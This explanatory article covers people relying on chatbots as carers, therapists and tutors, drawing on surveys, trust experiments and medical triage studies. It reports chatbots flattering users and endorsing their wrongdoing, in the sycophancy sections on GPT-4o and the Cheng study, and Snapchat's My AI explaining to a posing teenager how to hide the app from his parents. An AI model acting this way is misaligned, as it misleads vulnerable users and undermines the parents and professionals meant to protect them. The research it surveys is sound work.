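# Over-reliance and safeguarding when people use chatbots as carers or teachers

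## What does it mean to rely on a chatbot as a carer or a teacher?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with a person, usually in writing and sometimes by voice. Early chatbots, from the 1960s, chose their replies from a script. Most now run on large language models, which compose a new reply to each message. These chatbots came into general use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and people soon asked them questions they would otherwise have asked a doctor, a counsellor or a teacher. A pupil who asks for help with fractions in the afternoon may ask the same chatbot that evening about a rash, or about why she cannot sleep.

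Many of these users get good help, but a chatbot can sound like a knowledgeable and caring adult even when its answer is wrong, and there may be no professional watching when that happens. Researchers study the first problem as over-reliance. Schools and health services treat the second as safeguarding, the organised duty to protect children and adults at risk from abuse, neglect and other harm. Authorities in both sectors want assurance from makers, meaning evidence and checks that justify confidence in a product's safety for a stated use.

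### Five kinds of product

Chatbots that do some of a carer's or a teacher's work fall into five kinds of product, which differ mostly in what the maker says the product is for. Lawyers call this the intended purpose, and it largely decides whether medical device law applies.

A regulated medical device has a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating a condition. One example is Limbic, a chatbot that NHS mental health services use for triage. A wellness app offers help with stress, sleep or mood and makes no medical claim, though the conversation may look much the same to the user. A school tutor is for learning. Khanmigo, from the American non-profit Khan Academy, asks the pupil questions and avoids giving the answer outright. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, has no single sector or task. An AI companion is a chatbot that companies market, or people use,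 for friendship, romance or emotional support. Well-known examples are Replika and character.ai, where users can also create their own characters.

People do not keep to these categories. In *Talking to machines*, Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 for eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. Half of those who had used an assistant had used it for personal or social reasons, such as advice about a difficult situation or a chat about their feelings. Adults also use general-purpose chatbots for personal support. In *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, the charity Mental Health UK reports on a poll of 2,000 people. Of those who had turned to a chatbot for their mental health, 66% used a general-purpose one and 29% used one designed for mental health. Some users may not see a difference. The technology news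 site DIGIT, describing earlier research by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, reported that many children did not appear to distinguish between AI tools.

### How a chatbot produces a conversation

The five kinds of chatbot can be nearly the same program. A language model processes text in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. It uses all the text it has been given to calculate how likely each possible next piece is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The probabilities come from training, first on an enormous quantity of writing and then on examples and ratings of good replies, which make the model more likely to give helpful, polite answers and less likely to give dangerous ones. The company that runs the chatbot places hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, before the user's first message. These might set the model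 up as a patient maths tutor or a devoted girlfriend. The model does not change during a conversation, so the software gives it the instructions and the conversation so far with every new message. What companies call "memory" usually works the same way. The software saves notes on earlier chats and adds the relevant ones to the text, as it does with web search results.

A few lines of instructions that the user never sees can turn a chatbot from a tutor into a companion. The fluency of a reply is also a poor guide to its accuracy, because the same process produces true and false sentences.

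### What a professional brings

A nurse in the UK must be on the register of the Nursing and Midwifery Council, which can strike off anyone unfit to practise. The education secretary can ban someone from teaching in England. Therapists are a partial exception, because UK law lets anyone use the title "counsellor" or "psychotherapist", and registration is voluntary, through bodies such as the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP). Registration matters to a patient mainly when something goes wrong, because a named person must answer for it. A chatbot has no such registration. Its maker may answer to a regulator or a court, but that depends on the kind of product and where the user lives.

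Professionals are supervised, although this is less visible. BACP requires its practising members to discuss their cases regularly with a more detached colleague, and nurses and teachers work among people who may notice a poor decision. Usually nobody else reads a person's conversation with a chatbot. Professionals also know things that the person has not told them. A form tutor can see that a boy has lost weight, and a practice nurse has his medical records. A chatbot with memory has a lot of information about some users, but most of it is what they have chosen to type.

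Carers and teachers also have a duty to refer and report. A nurse who reaches the limit of her competence has to pass the patient on to someone else. A teacher who hears of abuse cannot promise to keep it secret and must tell the designated safeguarding lead, the staff member in an English school or college who receives and acts on such concerns. Teachers and health professionals in England and Wales are also legally required to tell the police when a girl discloses that she has undergone genital mutilation. A chatbot may answer the same disclosure with sympathy and a helpline number, but whether anyone else hears of it depends on the company's policies and on how the school or parent has set up the account. Children may also not know how to report a problem with the chatbot itself. Herbert and colleagues asked child users whether the tools they used had a way to report something, and 52%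 were unsure, while only 11% said that all of them did.

Comparing a chatbot with a professional assumes that one is available, and often none is. In Mental Health UK's poll, 41% of users gave ease of access as a reason for using a chatbot, and 24% gave long waits for treatment. For someone who has spent months on a waiting list, the realistic alternative may be no help at all. For others, the chatbot does replace a person. BACP's *Young people turning to AI as loneliness takes toll on mental health* reports that 46% of 16–24-year-olds had used AI instead of speaking to a real person about their mental health, and 20% instead of speaking to a therapist. BACP represents therapists, so it has an interest in the answer, and the figures don't show how many of that 20% could have got an appointment.

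### Trust, reliance and over-reliance

Relying on a chatbot means acting on what it says, whereas trust is an attitude towards it. Surveys often measure trust and leave readers to infer reliance, but people can trust a chatbot without relying on it. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026), a survey of 2,000 adults, 67% said they trusted language models for information about health issues. That figure doesn't measure how many had changed a dose or skipped an appointment because of one. People can just as easily rely on a chatbot without trusting it much. In *Me, myself and AI* (2025), a study by the British online safety organisation Internet Matters, a 16-year-old boy in a focus group of teenagers who regularly use chatbots said, "You can't really trust it that much."

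Appropriate reliance means following the chatbot when it is right and not when it is wrong. Over-reliance means acting on its output, or leaving a task to it, where doing so makes the user worse off. The harm from leaving a task to a chatbot matters most in education. Handing a mental task to a tool, known as cognitive offloading, is harmless when a shopkeeper uses a calculator. But a pupil who hands over an essay may get an excellent essay and still be worse off, because the point of the task was to learn to write one. Emotional dependence is a separate concern, and can arise even if the chatbot never says anything false. It means needing a chatbot for comfort or company so much that this causes distress or takes the place of other people.

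An invented example shows why over-reliance is easy to miss. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Two people use it, and each finds the right answer half the time when they reject the chatbot's. User A follows 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. User B follows 85% of the right answers but only 30% of the wrong ones.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (of 80) | 76 | 68 |
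| Wrong answers followed (of 20) | 18 | 6 |
| Answers rejected | 6 | 26 |
| Correct after rejecting | 3 | 13 |
| Correct in total | 79 | 81 |

A acts on three times as many of the chatbot's mistakes as the other user, but their totals differ by only two, so a study that reported only average accuracy would show them about equally well served. A would have done slightly better by accepting every answer, which gives a total of 80. If A had rejected the 18 wrong answers instead of acting on them, nine more questions would have come out right.

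B's scepticism also leads B to reject 12 right answers, compared with A's four, and 13 of B's 19 errors are B's own. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. In a vocabulary quiz, it hardly matters who made the mistake. But if one of the chatbot's 20 wrong answers tells a patient to stay at home with a heart attack, the important difference is that A accepts 90% of the wrong answers and B accepts 30%, which the total number of errors doesn't show.

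B has some ability to tell the chatbot's good answers from its bad ones, which A mostly lacks. A perfect judge would follow all 80 right answers, reject all 20 wrong ones and finish with 90. That ability has to come from prior knowledge, from checking, or from some sign in the answer that it is unreliable. Patients and pupils are unlikely to have the prior knowledge, since they usually ask because they do not know.

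### How common such use is

Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (24 November 2026) reports that children are much more likely to use chatbots than adults, about two-thirds of whom do. The survey covered 2,004 children aged 8 to 17, and their parents, in August and September. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), an account of the results by the online safety group Children of the Digital Age, says that 81% of children who use the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Of those users, 53% had used one for schoolwork or homework and 9% for company or someone to talk to; children could give more than one reason. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* adds that 35% of the child users used one daily. It also gives the 81% figure for ages 11 to 17, so there is some doubt about which age group the figure covers.

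Totals differ between surveys. In the research that DIGIT covered, 56% of 8–17-year-olds used AI, and 11% used it as someone to talk to or as a friend. Nominet's *Almost all young Brits use AI* (2026) surveyed 2,018 children of the same ages in November 2025. Use has grown quickly, but differences this large are probably also partly due to wording. "AI" covers more than "chatbot", and percentages of children who go online can't be compared directly with percentages of all children.

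In all of these surveys, only a minority use chatbots for company. Asking for personal advice is much more common, and a child who does so may not think of it as company. In Australia, 78% of the children Herbert and colleagues surveyed had used an assistant and 8% a companion. Of those who had used either, 33% had asked for advice about their physical health and 20% about their mental health or wellbeing. eSafety's *From homework to heartache* describes younger children who use AI mainly for fun and chat, and teenagers who increasingly ask it about their lives and health.

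The usual figure for adults who have used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing is 37%, cited in *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK. The number matches a poll that Censuswide ran for Mental Health UK in October and November 2025, which combined people who answered "regularly" with those who answered "occasionally". It looks high, because Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship and online side hustles* found that 54% of UK adults used AI tools at all. If both numbers were right, about two-thirds of AI users would have gone to a chatbot about their mental health, but in the Oxford Internet Institute's survey only 31% of regular users reported personal or emotional support of any kind. *Why are we turning to AI for mental health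 support?* (Gifford, 2026) cites a YouGov survey in which 59% of adults said they would never discuss their mental health with a chatbot. That result is just about compatible with the 37%, but the survey was commissioned by a counselling directory, which has its own stake in the subject. The safest reading is that millions of British adults use chatbots this way and that nobody has a precise count.

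Children who already need extra help seem to use chatbots more, and in more personal ways. Internet Matters surveyed 1,000 children aged 9 to 17 in spring 2025 and counted 188 as vulnerable because they had special educational needs support, a formal care plan, or a physical or mental health condition that requires professional help. Of these, 71% used chatbots, compared with 62% of the other children, and 17% had used companion-style ones, compared with 6%. Among the vulnerable users, 23% said they talked to a chatbot because they had no one else to speak to, about twice the share among all child users. Half of the vulnerable users had no concerns about following a chatbot's advice, compared with 40% of all child users. In the Australian survey, Herbert and colleagues also found more use of companion chatbots among children with a disability, especially those with a diagnosed mental health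 condition, and among teenagers who were not heterosexual, though only 96 such teenagers took part.

### What self-reports cannot show

These surveys record what people say they do. Herbert and colleagues recruited children through their parents from a commercial online panel, and they warn that some children may have hidden their use of companions out of embarrassment or to keep it from a parent. If so, the true figures would be higher than those reported.

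Cause is harder to establish, because a single survey could give the same results whether lonely children seek out chatbots or heavy use makes children lonelier. Asking users directly does not settle the question, since they can only guess what would have happened without the chatbot. In Mental Health UK's poll, 20% of those who had used a chatbot for their mental health said that it helped them avoid a potential crisis, and 11% said that it triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis.

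The surveys do not measure over-reliance either. To fill in the table above for real users, a researcher would need to know what the chatbot answered, whether the answer was right and what the person then did. A questionnaire about habits collects none of these. Records of real conversations can show what the chatbot answered, but not always. Children of the Digital Age describes one review of young people's chats in which the researchers could read what the users had typed but not the replies.

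## Why do people trust a chatbot as they would a person?

Surveys can show that people trust chatbots, but experiments are better at showing why, because a researcher can change one feature of a chatbot and keep the rest the same. Psychologists ran experiments like this with computers long before language models existed.

### Social habits

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote one of the first chatbots, ELIZA. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program looked for keywords in what a person typed and rearranged the sentence into a reply, so a remark about an unhappy mother might produce a request to hear more about the family. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can keep asking questions without knowing anything about the world. He was disturbed by how readily people confided in the program. His secretary, who had watched him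 build it, asked him to leave the room while she used it. He later wrote that even short exposure could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, at Stanford, offered a less alarming explanation in the 1990s. In one experiment from their research programme, people took a lesson on a computer and then rated it. Those who entered their ratings on the same computer rated it more favourably than those who used another one, as if out of politeness, though they denied this. Nass and Reeves concluded that people automatically apply social habits to anything that uses language and takes turns, without believing that it is alive.

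Modern chatbots give people far more to respond to. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. 68% rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% rated it as conscious when the questionnaire used that word. But when participants described in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. About a third mentioned the flow of the conversation, about a quarter the chatbot's grasp of their point of view, and slightly fewer its speed. People seem to respond more to the manner of the conversation than to any theory about the machine's mind, much as Nass and Reeves would have expected.

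### Fluent and confident answers

A person's confidence is some evidence that they know the answer. A doctor who doesn't know usually hesitates, and one who bluffs risks her reputation. A chatbot's tone is a much poorer guide, but readers still rate a chatbot as more competent when it expresses certainty, and are more likely to choose it as their main source.

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) compared how a chatbot's apparent competence and warmth affect trust. The study recruited 115 people, average age 21, to ask Google's Gemini 2.0 questions. For 58 of them, hidden instructions set the chatbot's warmth and competence to a low, medium or high level. On a seven-point scale, trust rose by 2.3 points between the least and most competent versions, but by only 0.6 between the coldest and warmest. Warmth made the chatbot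 seem 1.3 points more human, while competence had no clear effect on how human it seemed.

The other 57 participants used versions that differed in empathy. Trust rose by about half a point when the chatbot showed that it understood what the user felt. When it said it shared the feeling, participants found it more human but did not trust it more.

In the experiment, people distrusted a chatbot that seemed incompetent. The same model was behind every version, and participants had only its replies to judge it by, so their trust followed how competent it seemed. The experiment doesn't show that people can spot a chatbot that seems competent but is wrong, which is the problem for a patient or pupil who does not know the subject.

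### How training produces sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so is inaccurate or against the user's interest. It comes largely from training on people's approval. In the usual method, people see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. The company trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict these choices by giving each reply a score. If the scores are *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first reply is 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). The company then adjusts the chatbot so its replies score higher.

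This procedure doesn't distinguish between a reply that people liked because it was right and one they liked because it agreed with them. Suppose people pick the flattering reply 60% of the time when two replies are otherwise equally good. The reward model then learns to score flattery about 0.4 points higher. Training for a higher score will push the chatbot to flatter nearly every time, not 60% of the time, unless something else prevents it.

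*Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (Sharma et al., 2024) found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users heavily. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

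Training a chatbot to be friendly can have a similar result. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) compares five models with versions trained to sound warmer. The warm versions' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and the increase was largest when users expressed vulnerability. The warm versions were also 40% more likely to endorse a user's false belief, according to a summary for the Oxford Internet Institute (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026).

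### What flattery does to the person who receives it

In 1997, before there were language models, B. J. Fogg and Nass found that praise from a computer pleased people even when they knew it had nothing to do with their work. The newer worry is that flattery changes what people decide to do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied approval of the user's own conduct, which is harder to check than agreement with a false statement. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one of their examples, in which someone asked whether it had been all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human answer was that you should take your rubbish home if there are no bins, but GPT-4o called the person's intention "commendable".

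Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, so the human rate of siding with the writer was zero by design. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. The models tested included GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 family, which are no longer current, so the rates may not hold for today's chatbots.

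The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dilemma taken from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the difference, on seven-point scales, between participants who received affirmation and those who received criticism.

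| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, tone of reply varied | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

Some participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those the chatbot had criticised, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had affirmed. Yet people preferred the affirming chatbot, rating its competence 6 to 8% higher and its integrity 6 to 9% higher, and were 13% more willing to return to it. Some called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view.

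These effects are large for a single conversation, though part of the gap may come from the criticism. The experiments had no neutral group because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so a participant who came away more certain was not necessarily mistaken. Most of the outcomes are intentions recorded straight after the chat. But the later experiment, with the human and AI labels, pointed the same way as the two reported in the 2025 preprint of the same title.

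### Memory, availability and a borrowed role

When a chatbot mentions your exam, it is working from a saved note, but the remark may affect you as it would coming from a friend, who would usually have been thinking about you. Michael Robb, in a presentation on AI companions, says that long-term memory creates an illusion of a deepening relationship. This is plausible, but it is his observation, not an experimental result. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes Replika users who felt guilty about deleting or neglecting their companion. The paper proposes hypotheses for others to test, so these accounts show that such attachment occurs but not that memory causes it.

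The evidence on availability comes mainly from what users say. Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,009 users aged 13 to 18. A polling company carried it out in November 2025, according to the dataset's description in *UK national survey on teen AI companion user attitudes* (2026). Teenagers valued being able to talk at any hour and to say things without criticism or social consequences. Just over half (52%) had confided something serious at least once, although 44% said they would never choose an AI over a person for a serious matter. Confiding in a person has obvious risks, since a classmate may repeat a secret and a parent may be upset by it. The chatbot's company may store the conversation, but that risk is less vivid to a teenager.

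A chatbot can also gain authority from its role or from an institution. A pupil who opens a tutor through the school's website has reason to think that the school has checked it, and a patient may assume the same of a chatbot with a hospital's logo. Nass and Reeves found some evidence of this with televisions, where viewers rated the same news items more highly on a set labelled as a news specialist than on one labelled as general-purpose.

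There seems to be no equivalent experiment with a chatbot that carries a school crest, a health brand or the title "therapist". The nearest is the labelling experiment by Cheng and colleagues, in which participants said they trusted identical text more when they believed a person had written it. Flattery swayed their judgement just as much when they believed the text came from an AI, which is another reason to distinguish trust from reliance.

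### Does human-likeness itself cause over-trust?

Much of the policy debate rests on the assumption that people trust a chatbot more when it seems human. UK government guidance on AI products for schools, for instance, warns makers against designs that imply emotions or personhood. Some experiments support the assumption. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 Americans used a simulated language model that answered in text alone or in text and speech, and called itself either "I" or "the system". Speech made it seem more human. *Humanizing Machines* (2025), a review of design research, cites this experiment among others as evidence that "I" and emotional language make answers seem more credible and less risky.

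In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 Americans aged 11 to 15 two conversations between a chatbot and a pupil whose group had ignored her ideas. In one, the chatbot spoke as a friend and promised, "I've got your back no matter what happens." In the other, it gave similar advice but said that AI has no feelings. The children rated the friendly chatbot higher for trust (3.95 to 3.64 on a five-point scale) and much higher for emotional closeness (3.62 to 2.83), but didn't find it significantly more helpful. The trust result is weaker than the closeness result because it rests on a single question, and the researchers do not list it among the effects that held up when they added further controls. The friendly chatbot also praised the pupil more, so the study can't separate the effect of human-likeness from that of flattery.

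The largest experiment found that making a chatbot more human-like had no overall effect on trust. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues gave 2,400 people in six countries chatbots that varied in how human their design was (a human name and icon, informal language, varied response times) and how sociable they were (warmth, empathy, follow-up questions). Participants did see the most human version as more human-like. But in a game where they could hand the chatbot up to 100 points in the hope of a return, they entrusted virtually the same amount to the most and least human versions. The difference was 0.002 of a standard deviation, and further tests ruled out even a small effect. Ratings of the chatbot's competence did not change either, which may be why trust did not. There were some signs that human-like features raised self-reported trust in Brazil and lowered trust in Japan, but only about 100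 people used each version in each country.

This is good evidence about short, written chats on harmless subjects. Betting in a game is quite different from deciding to stop taking a medicine, and the researchers warn that the results could differ for medical advice or emotional crises. All four did the work at Google, which has a commercial interest in the answer. Still, two other studies agree with the result. Participants in the study by Kadambi and colleagues, a team that also included Google staff, cared far more about competence than warmth. In the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues, flattery distorted judgement to the same degree in a warm, human tone as in a neutral, mechanical one.

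So human-likeness alone looks like a weak cause of trust in adults, and agreement and apparent competence look like stronger ones. Human-likeness can still lead to over-reliance indirectly. Participants in the study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues sent more messages to the most human version, and more messages give a chatbot more chances to be wrong as well as useful. And if training for warmth makes a model less accurate but users trust it as much as before, they will follow more wrong answers.

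Human-like design may also partly limit the trust it creates, but only among users who notice when the chatbot fails. *Humanizing Machines* reports that such design raises expectations, so a single failure makes users angrier and less satisfied.

A flat, mechanical chatbot has drawbacks too. People who need help have to describe the problem first, and many find that embarrassing. In one experiment, children disclosed more about their mental health to a small humanoid robot than to an adult interviewer, apparently because they did not expect the robot to get them into trouble. A pupil who is ashamed to ask the teacher for a third explanation may ask a friendly chatbot. Whether this openness helps depends on what the chatbot does with the information.

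### Why children differ

The education researcher Nomisha Kurian argues that chatbots have an "empathy gap": a language model can produce sympathetic sentences and still miss what a child's words mean in that child's life. Children distinguish less firmly than adults between people and machines, so they are more likely to confide in a chatbot and more easily upset or persuaded when it responds badly. In one of Kurian's examples, an adult testing My AI, the chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat, posed as a teenager and said his parents wanted to delete the app. The chatbot recommended an honest conversation with them, then explained how to move the app to a device they wouldn't know about. The argument is conceptual, and its examples date from 2023 or earlier. Newer models may miss fewer cues, but the point about children does not depend on the model.

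Among teenage users in the Bangor survey, 56% thought that AI companions can think or understand, while 77% said it was false that they can feel. Andrew McStay, who co-led the survey, argues that the belief in understanding helps explain why teenagers take a chatbot's advice. In the survey, 53% expressed moderate or complete trust in that advice, but a single survey can't confirm the link. Many adults in the ten-country study called a chatbot conscious, so teenagers are not obviously more credulous than adults, though the questions were too different for a direct comparison.

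For most of these teenagers, the "companion" was a general-purpose chatbot. McStay (2026), in *Intimate Functionality*, reports that 78% used ChatGPT, that advice was the leading reason for use, and that only about 5% gave romance or sex as a reason. The researchers screened 1,279 teenagers to find 1,009 users, which implies that 79% of British teenagers have used an AI companion. That is many times the share of children who told Ofcom they used chatbots for company, probably because the Bangor team counted any of 31 listed applications. McStay also chaired the group behind a technical standard on "emulated empathy", so he has a stake in how regulators frame the problem.

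Younger children may be more open to a friendly style. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, younger participants trusted the friendly chatbot slightly more than older ones did. Of the children who expressed a preference, 67% chose the friendly chatbot and 14% chose the one that said it had no feelings. Among parents choosing for their child, the figures were 53% and 29%. Internet Matters' *Risky and unchecked AI chatbots are the new go to* reports that 35% of children who use chatbots said talking to one was like talking to a friend.

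### Illness, loneliness and disability

Researchers often group these as "vulnerability", but they affect users differently. Illness makes a wrong answer more harmful, and it also makes answers harder to check because pain, fear and tiredness leave little energy for consulting a second source. There is little direct evidence on whether physically ill people trust chatbots more. Kadambi and colleagues excluded anyone with a psychiatric or neurological disorder, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues avoided sensitive subjects. The Oxford finding on warm models is concerning because it suggests that a frightened patient may get a less accurate answer than a calm one.

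More is known about mental health. The Youth Endowment Fund's *One in four teens turn to AI chatbots for mental health support* draws on a survey of nearly 11,000 teenagers in England and Wales. A quarter had used a chatbot for such support in the past year, and the share was far higher among those affected by serious violence, whether as victims or perpetrators. In the study by Kim and colleagues, children who preferred the friendly chatbot were more anxious than the 35 or so who preferred the one without feelings, scoring 51.3 against 44.9 on a scale where the average child scores 50. The first group was therefore close to average, and the second was less anxious than average.

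Lonely people have a reason to return to a chatbot whether or not its answers are good. Kim and colleagues found that parents of children who preferred the friendly style reported somewhat poorer family relationships, but the differences in the children's own reports of isolation were too small to be sure of. Researchers have tested in separate trials whether such use leads to emotional dependence.

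Heavy use may be entirely reasonable for a disabled person. Knox and colleagues note that even simple voice assistants can help autistic adolescents and people with limited mobility or multiple sclerosis. Someone who finds telephone calls impossible may depend on a chatbot to book an appointment, and is better off for it. Such a user also has more to lose than most if the company changes or withdraws the product.

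## What happens when patients act on a chatbot's health advice?

In a 2026 poll by KFF, an American health policy organisation, 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year, and 41% of those said a major reason was to help them decide whether to see a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites this poll and a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which questions about personal symptoms became more common in the evening and at night. Few doctors' surgeries are open then, so a patient may have nobody else to ask before morning.

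Asking a chatbot for health advice can go wrong in three ways. The chatbot may have all the relevant facts and still be wrong. The patient may leave out a fact that would have changed the answer, such as that the pain came on suddenly. Or the chatbot may be right, and the patient may misread the answer or disregard it. A more knowledgeable chatbot would give fewer wrong answers, but it wouldn't do much to help patients who leave out important facts.

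### A chatbot alone and a chatbot with a patient

An Oxford-led study by Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues helps to separate these failures. It appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The team recruited 1,298 British adults, most with no medical training, and used ten written medical scenarios, each with symptoms, lifestyle details and a medical history. Participants had to work out what was wrong and what to do about it, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. A panel of doctors had already decided the right course of action for each scenario.

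The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever method they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, the models alone identified the condition in 95% of cases and the right next step in 56%. People who used the same models identified the condition less than 35% of the time and the right next step about 44% of the time. The control group identified the condition more than 40% of the time. Chatbot users were no better than the control group at identifying the next step, according to physician Kenny Lin's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

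The two drops have different causes. The models could nearly always identify the condition from the full scenario, so almost all the errors on that question arose in the conversation. But they often misjudged urgency even when given the full scenario, choosing the wrong next step 44% of the time, and the conversation raised that error rate by about 12 percentage points.

Participants were acting out an illness they didn't have, and a person in real pain might describe their symptoms better or worse. The models date from 2024. OpenAI has since retired the version used in the study and said, citing internal data, that its newer models make far fewer errors on health questions.

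### What patients leave out

About half of the mistakes seemed to happen because users gave too little information or left out the most relevant symptoms, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). One participant mentioned severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, but not where the pain was or how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion, but the missing details would probably have pointed to gallstones.

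Patients can hardly be expected to know which details matter. Bean told the American broadcaster NPR that doctors are "trained to ask you questions about symptoms," including ones a patient might not have thought to mention (Riddle, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026).

In one of the study's examples, two users asked GPT-4o about symptoms of a bleed on the brain. One said they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", with a stiff neck and an aversion to light, and it told them to seek emergency care. The other described a "terrible headache" with the same two symptoms, and it suggested painkillers and rest in a dark room. The second user contributed to the poor advice by leaving out the sudden onset, which a doctor would have asked about. But the model also made an error, because a bad headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light is a well-known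 warning sign of meningitis and gave it good reason to recommend urgent help.

An obvious remedy is for the chatbot to ask questions before it advises. Hua and colleagues rebuilt 500 real medical exchanges as short sequences in which the patient reveals a little more each time, and tested 11 models on 123 of them. Even when told to be brief, safe and focused on action, the models mostly advised too soon. Only 33.5% of their replies asked for more information when they should have done so before advising. The exact figure depends partly on the method, because the study limited replies to about 225 words and used another model, GPT-5.5, to classify them. OpenAI told the *New York Times* in March 2026 that its current models were about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question than the one in the Oxford study.

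The best evidence that a chatbot's follow-up questions help comes from people with real symptoms. In *SymptomAI* (2026), Breda, Yousif and colleagues at Google report on 13,917 American Fitbit users who described their own symptoms to an experimental chatbot running on Gemini 2.0 Flash between June 2025 and April 2026. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the chatbot. One let the user lead, as ordinary chatbots do, and the other four asked follow-up questions. All five listed possible diagnoses, and a list counted as accurate if the correct diagnosis was in the top five.

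The versions that asked questions were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. Accuracy did not clearly differ between using the standard interview that medical students learn (78%) and letting the model choose its own questions (72%). The chatbot's lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations.

That comparison slightly favours the chatbot, because the doctors couldn't ask their own questions or examine anyone. The researchers also relied on participants to report what a clinician later told them, and only 1,228 did. Above all, the study measured the quality of the list, not what people did with it, and a patient whose five possible diagnoses include the right one still has to decide whether to go to hospital that night.

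### When the model has the facts and misjudges the urgency

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, began testing whether it recommended the right level of care. Their study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), used 60 case descriptions written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. The versions varied the patient's race and gender, obstacles to getting care, and whether the message included a remark such as that someone else had played down the symptoms. The product apparently ran on GPT-5-mini in "thinking" mode.

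Half of the 960 answers concerned cases with one correct level of urgency, which three doctors had agreed on. The table gives the results for those answers.

| Correct advice | Answers | Right | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
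| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

The 52% failure rate that news reports focused on came from 64 emergency answers about only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In the asthma case, a 36-year-old was still wheezing after 12 hours and four doses from an inhaler, and one version included test results that pointed to impending respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health usually advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, often on the grounds that the patient could still speak in full sentences.

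During peer review the team added four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. The chatbot got all 128 answers on these right, so across all six emergencies it failed in 33 of 192 answers, or 17%. That figure is no more definitive than 52%, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose. In the published peer reviews, one reviewer objected that the 16 versions made the test look bigger than it was, since most of the variations barely changed the answers. The team found no clear effect of race or gender, but in borderline cases recommendations shifted in 13% of answers with a reassuring or alarming remark, compared with 3% without one.

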